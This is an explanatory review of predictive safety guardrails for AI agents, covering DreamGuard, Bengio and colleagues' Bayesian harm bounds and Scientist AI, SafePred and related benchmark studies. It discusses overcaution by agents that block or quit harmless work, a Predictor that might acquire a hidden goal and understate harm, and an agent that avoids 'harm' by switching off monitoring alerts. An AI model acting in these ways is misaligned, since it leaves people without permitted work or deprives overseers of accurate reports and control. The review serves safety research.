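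UNISafe relies on disagreement between networks, so it can miss a false prediction that the networks agree on. Cao and Bansal (2026) showed this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that crosses a slippery zone, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in any of the 1,500 training runs. The networks' disagreement stayed low throughout, and the filters used for comparison, including UNISafe, let the car hit an obstacle.

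Their own filter measures the error directly by comparing, after each step, the latent state that the model predicted with the one inferred from the new camera image. It uses past errors to set a radius around the next prediction and judges the action by the lowest safety value within that radius. This applies the worst-case rule to nearby states instead of to models. In the slippery zone, the errors grew, which widened the radius, and the filter steered the car away in time.

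An adaptive form of conformal prediction sets the radius. The filter aims for errors to exceed the radius in a share α of steps, and adjusts a working level α_t after each one:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ × (α − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. A lower α_t gives a wider radius. With α = 0.10 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss. The share of misses then approaches 10 percent even if the environment changes, with no need for exchangeability. In these settings, though, the guaranteed margin is 19 percentage points after 100 steps and about 2 after 1,000, so the guarantee says little about a short task.

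Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, because a very large one would include states that can't physically occur. Their guarantee for the capped version again assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs.

Checking predictions against results helps an agent avoid harm only if errors appear before the harm does. A storage agent could compare predicted and actual free space after every harmless step and become more cautious when they differ. But if its only mistake is believing that a second copy of some records exists, it may not observe an error until the records are gone.

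### Pass, hold or block

In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a similar check for language-model agents that use software tools. A small language model turns the instruction, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A recurrent world model combines these with its memory of earlier steps to predict the next latent state. DreamGuard uses this predicted state to compute two scores, one for immediate hazard and one for risk that has built up over the run. The second score matters when, for example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and then creates a public link, because each step can look harmless by itself.

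To train the second score, the researchers labelled not only the first hazardous step but also the three before it, with values of 1, 0.51 and 0.26 going backwards. DreamGuard averages this score over recent steps in two ways and combines both averages with the immediate hazard:

S = 1 − (1 − w₁p₁)(1 − w₂p₂)(1 − w₃p₃)

where each p is a score and each w a weight. If the three weighted scores are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, S is 0.61, so several weak signals can add up to an alarm. The decision is then:

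- Block the action if the immediate hazard reaches one threshold.
- Otherwise, hold it if S reaches another.
- Otherwise, let it pass.

Lin and colleagues set both thresholds using conformal prediction on safe runs, allowing a lower false-alarm rate for blocking. They calibrated the thresholds on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, and used the same values on three others.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs with an alarm | Safe runs with an alarm |
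|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The rise in false alarms from 3.7 to 29.4 percent shows what can happen when exchangeability fails. The 3.7 percent figure, from SafetyDrift, is also imprecise because it seems to rest on a single false alarm in about 27 safe runs, as suggested by the fact that all the alarm rates on that benchmark are multiples of 1/27. On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3 percent of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. Each call took about 25 milliseconds, compared with several seconds for guardrails in which a language model reasons about each action.

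The researchers also tested DreamGuard on a live GPT-5.1 agent that used simulated tools in 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases. The safety rate rose from 18.75 percent without a guardrail to 72.92 percent, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 94.23 to 90.38 percent, a difference of two tasks. The best competing guardrail completed as many harmless tasks but kept the agent safe in three fewer unsafe cases. For this test the researchers set α to 0.6, which would permit an alarm on 60 percent of safe runs, so the conformal guarantee does not explain why so few harmless tasks were lost.

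DreamGuard samples one next state for each action and returns risk scores, not a set of possible futures with probabilities. A score of 0.6 could represent either a likely minor harm or an unlikely disaster, and it doesn't indicate whether more information would remove the danger. When DreamGuard holds an action, something else has to decide whether to ask a person, run a check or find a safer alternative.

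### Agents that may quit

An agent can also decide for itself to stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a test in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts and door locks. The instructions are well-meant but leave out something important. In one task, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

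Some agents received the ordinary instructions, and some were also told that they could quit. A third group received detailed instructions to quit if no available action was safe, or if they lacked the information to act carefully. They were not to quit if another action was definitely safe, or if they could first learn more through safe actions. Agents following these instructions would check before refusing, in line with value-of-information reasoning.

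Another language model graded safety and helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 3. The detailed instructions raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Just allowing the agent to quit raised safety by 0.17.

| Model | Safety, ordinary instructions | Safety, detailed instructions | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
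| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 | 1.30 | −0.13 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

The average loss of helpfulness came from the six commercial models, which lost about 0.10 in helpfulness and gained 0.64 in safety. The six open models gained little safety and became slightly more helpful. All twelve models date from 2024 or 2025, and the newest commercial one, GPT-5, was already much safer without the extra instructions.

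Adding a paragraph to a prompt takes almost no effort, so this is a worthwhile first defence. But it depends on the model noticing the danger, and the agents had no simulator. Every task was also designed to contain a risk, so the results don't show how often these agents would abandon harmless work. Bonagiri and colleagues call quitting a coarse mechanism and suggest that agents should learn to choose between asking for clarification, requesting permission and stopping. If the storage agent quit, it would give up the 4.9 that archiving is worth.

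### Showing a person more than one future

Asking for approval doesn't help much if the person sees only the proposed action. For example, someone short of space is likely to say yes to "Delete 40 old snapshots?" *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes that agents show people several simulated futures before asking them to approve a step.

In their example, an agent booking a trip prefers a cheap connecting flight with a one-hour layover. An ordinary request for approval would show only this flight. The proposed interface would also show its 30 percent risk of delay and a later flight that avoids this risk for 50 dollars more. It might also show a route through another airport that the traveller hadn't considered. The later flight is the better choice if a delay would cost the traveller more than 50/0.3, or about 167 dollars. The agent can't know how much a delay would cost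 the traveller, but the traveller may know that missing the connection would mean missing a wedding.

An agent that consults a person should therefore ask for information the simulator lacks. The storage agent could show the owner the three outcomes of deleting now with their probabilities, the two outcomes of archiving, and the facts that distinguish these outcomes. The owner might know about an annual audit, or might say that the records are worthless after all.

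He and Lim discuss how far ahead the futures should reach, how many to show and in how much detail. More futures make comparison possible but take more effort to read, and near-identical ones add nothing. A simulation can also mislead the person, especially if a language model has left out a dependency or produced an overly optimistic future. He and Lim propose a design but don't report a user study, so whether people make better decisions this way still needs to be tested. Asking also takes up a person's time. If that time is worth more to the owner than the answer, which is worth 3.6, the agent should archive the snapshots without asking.

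### The agent that never acts

An agent that takes every conceivable disaster into account may never do anything. Suppose a simulator adds a one-in-a-million chance that moving the snapshots corrupts the company's main database, at a value of −10 million. This lowers the expected value of archiving by 10, from 4.9 to −5.1. A language model can keep inventing such disasters, and their probabilities wouldn't matter if the agent judged each action only by its worst imaginable outcome.

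A version of DreamGuard trained without the first stage raised an alarm on every unsafe run in ASSE-Security, but also on 92 percent of the safe ones. It would look perfect if judged only on the unsafe runs, so any test of a guardrail also needs harmless tasks.

One reply is to have the agent ignore any outcome whose probability is below a set floor. This removes the invented database disaster, and few simulators can estimate a one-in-a-million risk anyway. But the floor has to be far lower than any limit the owner cares about. With a floor of 1 percent, the agent would ignore action C's 0.5 percent chance of permanent loss and treat the action as a certain gain of 10. The floor also has to apply to groups of outcomes, since someone can divide any disaster into variants that each fall below it. It has to allow for repetition too, because agents that take 10,000 actions a day, each with an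 independent one-in-a-million risk, have a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster within 100 days.

An agent can often avoid having to settle such small probabilities by taking a reversible first step. It could block access to the snapshots for a day to see whether any job fails, and limit the damage by restoring access immediately if one does. This test could still miss a quarterly job, which probably won't run that day.

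The third reply is to add "do nothing" to the table, with its own possible outcomes. The imagined database disaster looked decisive because it applied only to archiving, but a full disk can corrupt a database too. Suppose leaving the snapshots in place gives a 30 percent chance that the disk fills up and orders stop for a day, an outcome valued at −50. Doing nothing then has an expected value of −15, which is worse than deleting immediately (−12.6) and much worse than archiving.

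If cold storage is unavailable, deleting the snapshots has a higher expected value than doing nothing, but the limit on irreversible loss forbids it. Deleting also has a higher average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases, at 412 compared with 50 for doing nothing. Searching the logs first would resolve the conflict, because the agent would leave the snapshots alone if it found a dependency. The expected value of this option is 0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × (−15) − 2 = 5.5. If the agent can't run the search, it should ask the owner, who can weigh a day without orders against a small chance of losing the records forever. If the owner doesn't answer before the disk fills up, the agent should leave the snapshots in place, because orders can resume but the records may not exist anywhere else.

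## Bounding the probability of harm when the true model is unknown

The three models of the snapshot deletion estimate the probability of permanent loss at 0.001, 0.010 and 0.049. A plain average treats the models as equally plausible, and the worst-case rule uses the highest estimate, however badly that model fits the evidence. Bayes' rule instead weights each model according to the evidence. Under certain assumptions, an agent can use these weights to calculate an upper limit on the true probability of harm without knowing which model is true.

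### Weighing theories by the evidence

A theory, in this context, is a complete model of the world that assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. Each theory τ starts with a prior probability P(τ). After the agent has observed data D, the theory's posterior probability is

P(τ | D) = P(τ) × P(D | τ) / Σ P(τ′) × P(D | τ′)

where the sum covers all the theories. A theory gains weight if it gave the observed data a higher probability than its rivals did.

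Suppose the three models of the deletion are the only possible theories and start with equal priors of 1/3. Evidence from manuals and test restores then changes their weights to 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. This is a simplified example, since a real storage system allows far more than three theories. If a trial deletion on a copy of the system now destroys a needed record, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the theory gave to a loss:

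0.70 × 0.001 : 0.25 × 0.01 : 0.05 × 0.049 = 0.0007 : 0.0025 : 0.00245

The new weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.12, 0.44 and 0.43. A single loss raises the weight of theory 3 from 0.05 to 0.43. Fifty trial deletions without a loss would instead lower it to 0.005.

### Why the average can be too low

Before any trial deletion, the average probability of loss, weighted by the posterior, is

0.0007 + 0.0025 + 0.00245 ≈ 0.0057

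If the weights are reasonable, this is a good forecast across many similar decisions. But if theory 3 is true, the forecast is almost nine times too low for this decision.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem using the example of a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. If the agent averages their estimates of the probability of harm, the majority can outweigh the member who is right about a danger. The highest estimate, however, can't be lower than the correct member's. Since some theories are much less plausible than others, the agent also needs a rule for which ones to include.

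Suppose the owner allows a 2 percent risk of permanent loss.

| Estimate | Probability of loss | Decision with a limit of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of all three theories | 0.0057 | Allow |
| Maximum over theories 1 and 2 | 0.010 | Allow |
| Maximum over all three theories | 0.049 | Block |

The decision depends entirely on whether the agent keeps a theory with a weight of 5 percent. (With the owner's earlier limit of one in a thousand, all three estimates would block the deletion.)

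### A bound for independent observations

Bengio and colleagues assume that the true theory is in a countable, possibly infinite, list of theories and has a prior probability above zero. Harm is a yes-or-no event, and every theory assigns it a probability in each situation. Their first result also requires that the observations are independent draws from the true theory and that no two theories make identical predictions.

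Under these conditions, the posterior weight of the true theory approaches 1 as data accumulate. To see why, compare the true theory τ* with a rival τ. Each observation z adds

ln( P(z | τ*) / P(z | τ) )

to the logarithm of the ratio of their weights. The average of this term under the true theory is the relative entropy between the two, which is positive whenever they differ. If theory 3 is true, each trial deletion shifts the balance from theory 1 towards theory 3 by an average of

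0.049 × ln(0.049/0.001) + 0.951 × ln(0.951/0.999) ≈ 0.144

Theory 1 starts with a lead of 14 to 1, and ln 14 is 2.64, so the lead disappears after about 18 trial deletions on average.

The harm bound follows in a few lines. Let w be a theory's weight and h the probability of harm it gives to an action. The agent picks the "cautious" theory c, for which w × h is highest. Once the true theory has the highest weight,

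w* × h_c ≥ w_c × h_c ≥ w* × h*

The first step holds because w* is the largest weight, and the second because c has the largest product. Dividing by w* gives h_c ≥ h*, so the cautious theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true theory's.

In the example, the products are 0.0007, 0.0025 and 0.00245, so theory 2 has the largest by a small margin and the estimate is 0.010. The agent would allow the deletion. If theory 3 is true, this is a mistake, and the theorem doesn't rule it out because theory 3 doesn't yet have the highest weight. The theorem guarantees that the bound will hold after enough data but doesn't specify how much, so it is little help to an agent that has to decide now.

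### A bound for dependent observations

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees later. Without independence, the true theory may never dominate. Bengio and colleagues show that it is still unlikely to lose most of its weight.

Let w be the true theory's current weight, P*(z) the probability it gives to the next observation z, and M(z) the weighted average of the probabilities that all the theories give to z. By Bayes' rule, the new weight is w × P*(z) / M(z). The average of 1 divided by the new weight is then

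Σ P*(z) × M(z) / (w × P*(z)) = (1/w) × Σ M(z) ≤ 1/w

so 1/w doesn't rise on average. By a result called Ville's inequality, a positive quantity with this property has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. Setting k = 1/δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior.

This suggests which theories to keep. The agent ranks them by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept, and

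P(harm | τ*) ≤ max over kept theories of P(harm | τ)

In the example, the shares are 1 for theory 1, 0.25/0.95 = 0.26 for theory 2 and 0.05 for theory 3. With α = 0.10, the agent keeps the first two and allows the deletion. But since each prior was 1/3, this α gives a guarantee only for δ above 0.30, or slightly less than 70 percent confidence. For 90 percent confidence, α must be below 0.033, so the agent also keeps theory 3 and blocks the deletion.

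More theories make the rule more cautious. With 1,000 equally likely theories, 90 percent confidence requires α below 0.0001, so a theory with very little support can block an action.

### A test with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on ten simulated slot machines. Each machine had ten visible yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determined which features added to the reward. A machine's average reward was the number of listed features it had, and random noise made individual rewards vary. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists corresponded to a theory. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so seeking high rewards conflicted with safety. An episode lasted at most 25 plays, and the researchers averaged the results over 10,000 episodes.

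The guardrails blocked any play whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeded a limit. One guardrail used the posterior average, two used the cautious rules, and a fourth used the true theory for comparison.

When α was close to 0, the guardrail that took the maximum over the kept theories rejected almost every play, so it had few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The guardrail designed for independent data was about as cautious as this one was at a low α.

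The experiment shows how caution trades off against reward, but it does not show that taking a maximum balances the two better than averaging does. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 90 percent guarantee requires α below about 0.0001, and at such cautious settings the agent did very little. At high values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of plays whose true probability of causing an explosion was 0.5.

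### Scientist AI

The theorems don't explain where the theories would come from or how a computer could weigh them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system for this called Scientist AI. It combines a world model that generates theories to explain the data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They would train it to explain what it observes and not to pursue goals. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another agent's proposed action would cause various harms, and block the action if the risk was too high.

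They expect such a system to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. But that solution is the posterior given the available data. If the data contain little about how newer backups work, the posterior may underestimate the risk of deletion, and more computation won't correct the error.

LawZero, the Montreal research organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing the idea. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the central component, the Predictor, has the single aim of modelling the world accurately and neutrally. The most detailed design comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It adds three main elements:

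- Developers label the training data to separate facts from claims. If an administrator's note says that all backups are complete, the data record only that the administrator wrote this. Whether the backups are complete is a separate statement, to which the Predictor assigns a probability.
- A component called the Explainer proposes statements that could matter to a question, such as "newer backups store only changes". The Predictor judges how likely they are, and the system averages over several sets of them.
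- Training never rewards a prediction for its effects. A guardrail that learned from user approval, for example, might come to understate risks because users like to hear yes.

The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system releases an output with the odds if it withholds it. It blocks the output if releasing it would raise the logarithm of the odds by more than a set amount. This limit is relative, so an increase in the probability of harm from 0.1 to 0.57 percent counts about as much as one from 10 to 39 percent. The design also assumes that withholding is safe, so cases where inaction is risky, such as when a disk is about to fill up, need separate analysis.

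The Predictor's estimate is a posterior average, so this guardrail doesn't take the maximum that the 2024 paper recommended. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests basing the decision on the upper end of a range of probabilities instead. The guardrail could then release an output, withhold it or defer the decision. For the snapshots, the range from 0.001 to 0.049 includes the limit of 0.02, which would be a good reason to ask the owner.

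### What the 2026 safety theorem covers

The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty* is about the risk that the Predictor itself develops a hidden goal and understates harm in order to reach it. It states that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

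Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because a large harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users to allow such a harm. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the estimate depends heavily on that assumption, since one mistaken belief about what harms people could cause all 10,000 errors at once.

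Neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors with similar training errors would show that R is large, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small.

The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, which are the storage agent's main problem. The paper reports no experiments with a trained Predictor and only lists requirements for labelling the data. Its case for using Scientist AI as a guardrail is therefore theoretical.

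### If the true theory is missing

All the harm bounds fail if the true theory isn't on the list. The 2024 paper gives the example of a fair coin when the only theories are that it lands heads 60 percent or 40 percent of the time. Each head multiplies the ratio of the first theory's weight to the second's by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. When heads are ahead by 20, the ratio is more than 3,000 to 1 in favour of the first theory, and when tails are ahead by 20, it is just as high for the second. With enough tosses, both happen again and again, so the posterior repeatedly puts nearly all the weight on one false theory and then on the other.

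With independent data, the posterior usually settles on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth overall, but those theories can still be wrong about a rare harm. If no theory includes a clean-up program that is deleting the other copies, the true risk may be higher than all three estimates.

Bengio and colleagues replied in 2026 that their list would include every causal model expressible in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code, at any length, so it could contain every known scientific theory. The prior strongly favours short descriptions to make so many theories manageable.

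This makes it much more likely that the list contains the truth, but it weakens the earlier bound. If each extra bit of description halves the prior, a theory that takes 100 bits has a prior of around 10^−30. To be sure of keeping that theory, the agent would need an even smaller α, and it would then also keep huge numbers of other theories. Some of them would probably predict disaster from any action. The 2024 paper lists this overcaution as an open problem and suggests that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to give the agent evidence against such theories.

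### Approximating the posterior

No computer can weigh every possible program, so a real system has to approximate the posterior. An ensemble of models is a rough approximation, but a small one easily misses unlikely theories. If five models were random draws from the posterior in the example, theory 3 would be absent 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵).

The 2024 paper proposes training a neural network to estimate the posterior quickly, and adds that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that the Scientist AI plan anticipates very efficient learning of theories from data. For existing language models, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) proposes testing whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, how far they are from an exact Bayesian calculation, and whether the errors lead to worse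 choices of experiment.

Bengio and colleagues propose a safety margin to account for approximation error. If the Predictor estimates the risk at 0.0057 and its error is at most 0.01, the posterior average is at most 0.0157, which is below a limit of 0.02. When the possible error is larger, the system should abstain.

Such a margin is only as reliable as the estimate of the error. The accuracy argument in the 2026 paper covers most questions the system will receive, but allows for rare ones on which the system is confidently wrong. An agent that proposes many actions and keeps those that pass the check tends to find these exceptions, much as choosing the best-looking forecast tends to select an overestimate. The 2024 paper describes this as an open problem, and the 2026 paper suggests a separate estimator of the Predictor's error as future work.

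### Defining harm

The 2026 paper leaves the definition of harm to the designers. It acknowledges that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but argues that the definition doesn't need to be perfect because it affects only the guardrail, not the Predictor's training. An agent whose actions have to pass the guardrail may still exploit a gap in the definition, and the paper doesn't cover the safety of agents built around the Predictor.

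Their second reply is that the Predictor can take several interpretations into account. Suppose the rule is "do not destroy records that anyone needs", and there is a 10 percent chance that "needs" includes records kept only for legal reasons. If deletion would break the rule with probability 0.30 on that reading and 0.005 on the other, the average is

0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.005 = 0.0345

A limit of 0.02 would block the deletion, although the more likely reading permits it.

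Sometimes the data can't distinguish two definitions of harm. For example, one theory might define "harm" as the loss of records, and another as the monitoring system reporting a loss. Both fit the data equally well as long as the monitoring works, but an agent that used only the second could avoid "harm" by switching off the alerts. The 2024 paper shows that with a small enough α the agent very probably keeps both theories until the monitoring first fails. If the true theory counts tampering with the monitoring as harm, the maximum then gives the agent a reason not to tamper.

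### Small risks over many actions

Small risks add up even when a guardrail uses the true theory. In the slot-machine test, many explosions still occurred with the guardrail that used the true theory when it allowed plays with a risk of up to 0.1. If every play carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 plays would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 percent.

When the true theory is unknown, the risks of separate actions are also linked. Suppose the storage agent makes 100 similar deletions, and the true theory gives the probability of loss for each one.

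| Theory | Weight | Chance of at least one loss in 100 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 63.4% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 99.3% |
| Weighted average | | 27.5% |

Treating the deletions as independent events with a risk of 0.0057 each would overstate the chance of at least one loss, putting it at 43 percent, because the losses cluster under the more pessimistic theories. If theory 3 is true, the agent should expect about five losses. This is another reason for a simulator to keep the same model throughout a rollout and average only at the end.

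The 2026 paper acknowledges that many individually acceptable outputs can together pose an unacceptable risk. It treats the safety of the whole sequence as a separate condition that developers must check or assume. For tasks of limited length, it suggests a risk budget but leaves the details to future work.

A simple budget could subtract each action's upper bound on the probability of harm from a total of 0.02. If each deletion has a bound of 0.010, the agent could make two. The sum of the risks is an upper limit on the chance of any harm, even if the risks are linked.

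The budget also has to allow for the possibility that the bound is wrong. In the 2024 result for dependent data, δ is the probability that the bound fails at one or more steps, so it doesn't grow with the number of actions, but it does add to the total chance of harm. With δ = 0.10 and a budget of 0.02, the chance of harm is only guaranteed to be at most 12 percent. To guarantee the owner's limit of one permanent loss in a thousand, δ and the budget must add up to no more than 0.001. In the three-theory example, α would then have to be below about 0.0003, and the agent would keep theory 3 until its weight had fallen that far.

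## Whether simulation has made agents safer in tests

Even an accurate forecast does not make an agent safer if the agent ignores or misreads it. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams gave language models simulated consequences and measured how the models used them, with mixed results. A guardrail called SafePred did well in its developers' tests, but a later comparison found that guardrails of this kind helped some agents and not others. Nearly all of these tests used only one forecast per action.

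### A guardrail that forecasts delayed harm

Many guardrails judge an action only by the current situation. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) call these guardrails reactive and give examples of harm they miss. An agent setting up a software project may change the computer's own version of Python. This solves the immediate problem but can break other programs, and fixing them may require reinstalling the system. Another agent may delete old logs, making a later audit impossible.

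SafePred checks agents that operate a computer through its ordinary programs. It works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A language model receives the action, the contents of the screen, the task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of safety policies.
3. It writes a short-term forecast of how the screen will change and a long-term forecast of how the action will affect the task, such as whether it creates an obstacle that nobody can reverse.
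4. It lists the policies that these outcomes would break, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is low enough, the agent acts. Otherwise it receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes something else.

SafePred predicts a single future for each action, in the short term and the long term, without assigning probabilities. The long-term forecast skips the steps in between because Chen and colleagues consider long rollouts too unreliable when screens change unexpectedly or an attacker interferes.

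SafePred was tested on two benchmarks, OS-Harm and WASP. OS-Harm covers office programs, browsers and code editors. Some of its tasks involve prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. In others, the agent may cause harm through carelessness, for instance by storing passwords as plain text. WASP tests prompt injection on GitHub and Reddit pages. The agent was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and both SafePred and its reactive competitor HarmonyGuard used Qwen3-Max. The table gives percentages of tasks.

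| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed policy | OS-Harm: completed | OS-Harm: both | WASP: followed policy | WASP: completed | WASP: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 | 51.2 |
| Safety instructions only | 95.0 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 77.4 | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0 | 24.0 | 23.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 67.9 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 96.4 |

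An agent can score well on policy compliance just because it achieves little. On OS-Harm, the agent followed the policies but failed the task 65 percent of the time, both without a guardrail and with SafePred. The WASP result is more impressive. SafePred raised both compliance and task completion, so the safety gain there can't have come from blocking work.

### Where SafePred's gains came from

Chen and colleagues class all the WASP attacks as short-term risks, so the WASP result doesn't show that SafePred can foresee delayed harm. The better test is the part of OS-Harm that they class as long-term, which has 44 tasks, judging by the percentages. The agent followed the policies in 41 of them without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. If SafePred made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time.

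The agent completed about as many long-term tasks with SafePred as without a guardrail. Chen and colleagues report a success rate of 35.0 percent with SafePred, but this is the same as their figure for the whole benchmark. Their other results imply 25 percent, which would be 11 tasks, compared with 10 without a guardrail. With safety instructions alone, the agent also complied fully on these tasks but completed only one of them.

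Removing the long-term forecast returned compliance and completion to about the levels measured without a guardrail. This fits the claim that the forecast helps, but again the results changed on only a few tasks.

Another test compared how well guardrails recognise danger by having each one label every step of recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6 percent of the time, HarmonyGuard 89.5 percent and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b 89.4 percent. The last of these raised fewer false alarms than SafePred, flagging 2.5 percent of safe steps compared with 4.5 percent. SafePred's large lead on WASP therefore probably came more from the guidance it gave the agent after blocking an action than from recognising more dangers.

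The quality of the forecasting model also matters. Across six forecasting models, compliance on OS-Harm ranged from 92 to 99 percent and completion from 19 to 38 percent. Chen and colleagues report that weaker models often mistook reasonable exploration for danger. They also trained a small model, SafePred-8B, on forecasts that larger models made for OS-Harm. Because they tested it on the same benchmark, its results may overstate how well it would work elsewhere.

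*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three other predictive guardrails. SafeMCP looks ahead in the agent's environment and can both withhold tools in advance and intervene immediately. JANUS trains the forecast and the safety verdict together, and favours forecasts that improve the verdict. SeerGuard, which protects agents that operate phones, screens the user's instruction and then predicts the next state for each action. The term "next-state prediction" suggests that SeerGuard predicts one future, but Zhao and colleagues do not say how many futures any of the three guardrails predicts.

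### Chains of events after a piece of advice

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated several futures in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, but for written advice rather than actions with tools. After a language model answers a question, a second model lists events that could follow if people acted on the answer. It rates each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and estimates whether it would take days, months or years to appear. It then lists what could follow from each event, until it reaches a set depth or only unlikely events remain.

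The program selects the events that rank highest for likelihood and severity, then prompts the model to identify the groups of people they would affect and describe each group's likely concerns. The first model uses these descriptions to rewrite its answer. To avoid running the simulation for every question, Sun and colleagues also trained a model on 12,000 prompts to prefer the rewritten answers.

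GPT-4o compared the rewritten answers with answers from three other methods of improving a response, such as a debate between several models. When an older open model, Wizard-Vicuna-13B, wrote the advice and GPT-4o-mini ran the simulation, the rewritten answers won 76 to 83 percent of comparisons on SafeRLHF, a set of harmful requests. They won 52 to 61 percent on WildGuardMix, where long stories often disguise the harmful request. The advantage on both sets was smaller when GPT-4o-mini also wrote the advice, perhaps because it already predicted more of the consequences by itself. The trained model also did better than its competitors, though many comparisons ended in a tie.

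Sun and colleagues also collected 100 prompts to test for indirect harm, where the request looks harmless but following the advice could hurt someone. They report an improvement of more than 20 percent in recognising these cases. But the human annotators who labelled the prompts started from consequences generated by a language model, which may favour a method that works similarly.

One historical test used a plan like Volkswagen's use of software to cheat emissions tests, described without names or dates. The simulator predicted investigations and public outcry, and the rewritten answer advised against the plan. This is weak evidence of foresight, because the scandal was probably in the simulator's training data.

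The likelihood labels are also too coarse for decisions like the storage agent's. A 2 percent chance of permanent loss and a 0.1 percent chance would probably both count as "low", although only the second is within the owner's limit. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the uncertainty in the chains of events. In a sample of errors from the simulated chains, 72 percent were causal, such as an event that wouldn't result from the one before it.

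### Agents with an accurate simulator

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* used a copy of the real environment as the simulator for four kinds of task, including navigation, robot manipulation and a box-pushing puzzle. An agent could try an action in the copy, observe the result and then decide what to do in the real environment. This largely ruled out poor forecasts as an explanation if the simulator didn't help. The researchers tested nine models that can process images, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families.

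Access to the simulator lowered the average success rate of six models, left one unchanged and slightly raised two. Llama-4-Maverick's rate fell from 35 to 27 percent, while GPT-5's rose from 47 to 48 percent. When the researchers required the agents to simulate before acting, the average success rate across models fell on every kind of task.

The models varied widely in how often they used the simulator. On these tasks, Llama-4-Maverick used it in 99.6 percent of cases and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 7 percent. The researchers also asked the models questions about images and let them request a short generated video as an aid. Five of the nine models requested one in fewer than 1 percent of cases, and the videos made almost no difference to accuracy.

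The most common problems were repeating the same actions and continuing to plan without making progress. Other agents misread the simulated result. Agents also succeeded less often when they called the simulator more, but this doesn't show that the extra calls did harm, because agents may simulate more on harder tasks, where they are also more likely to fail.

The researchers noticed that agents tended to use simulation to confirm guesses they had already made. They suggest that an agent should instead propose several hypotheses, simulate each one and keep the one that best matches what it observes. They didn't test this, and each simulation call returned only one predicted state. They measured whether agents completed their tasks, so the study gives no direct evidence about safety. It shows that an accurate forecast isn't enough if the agent can't use it well.

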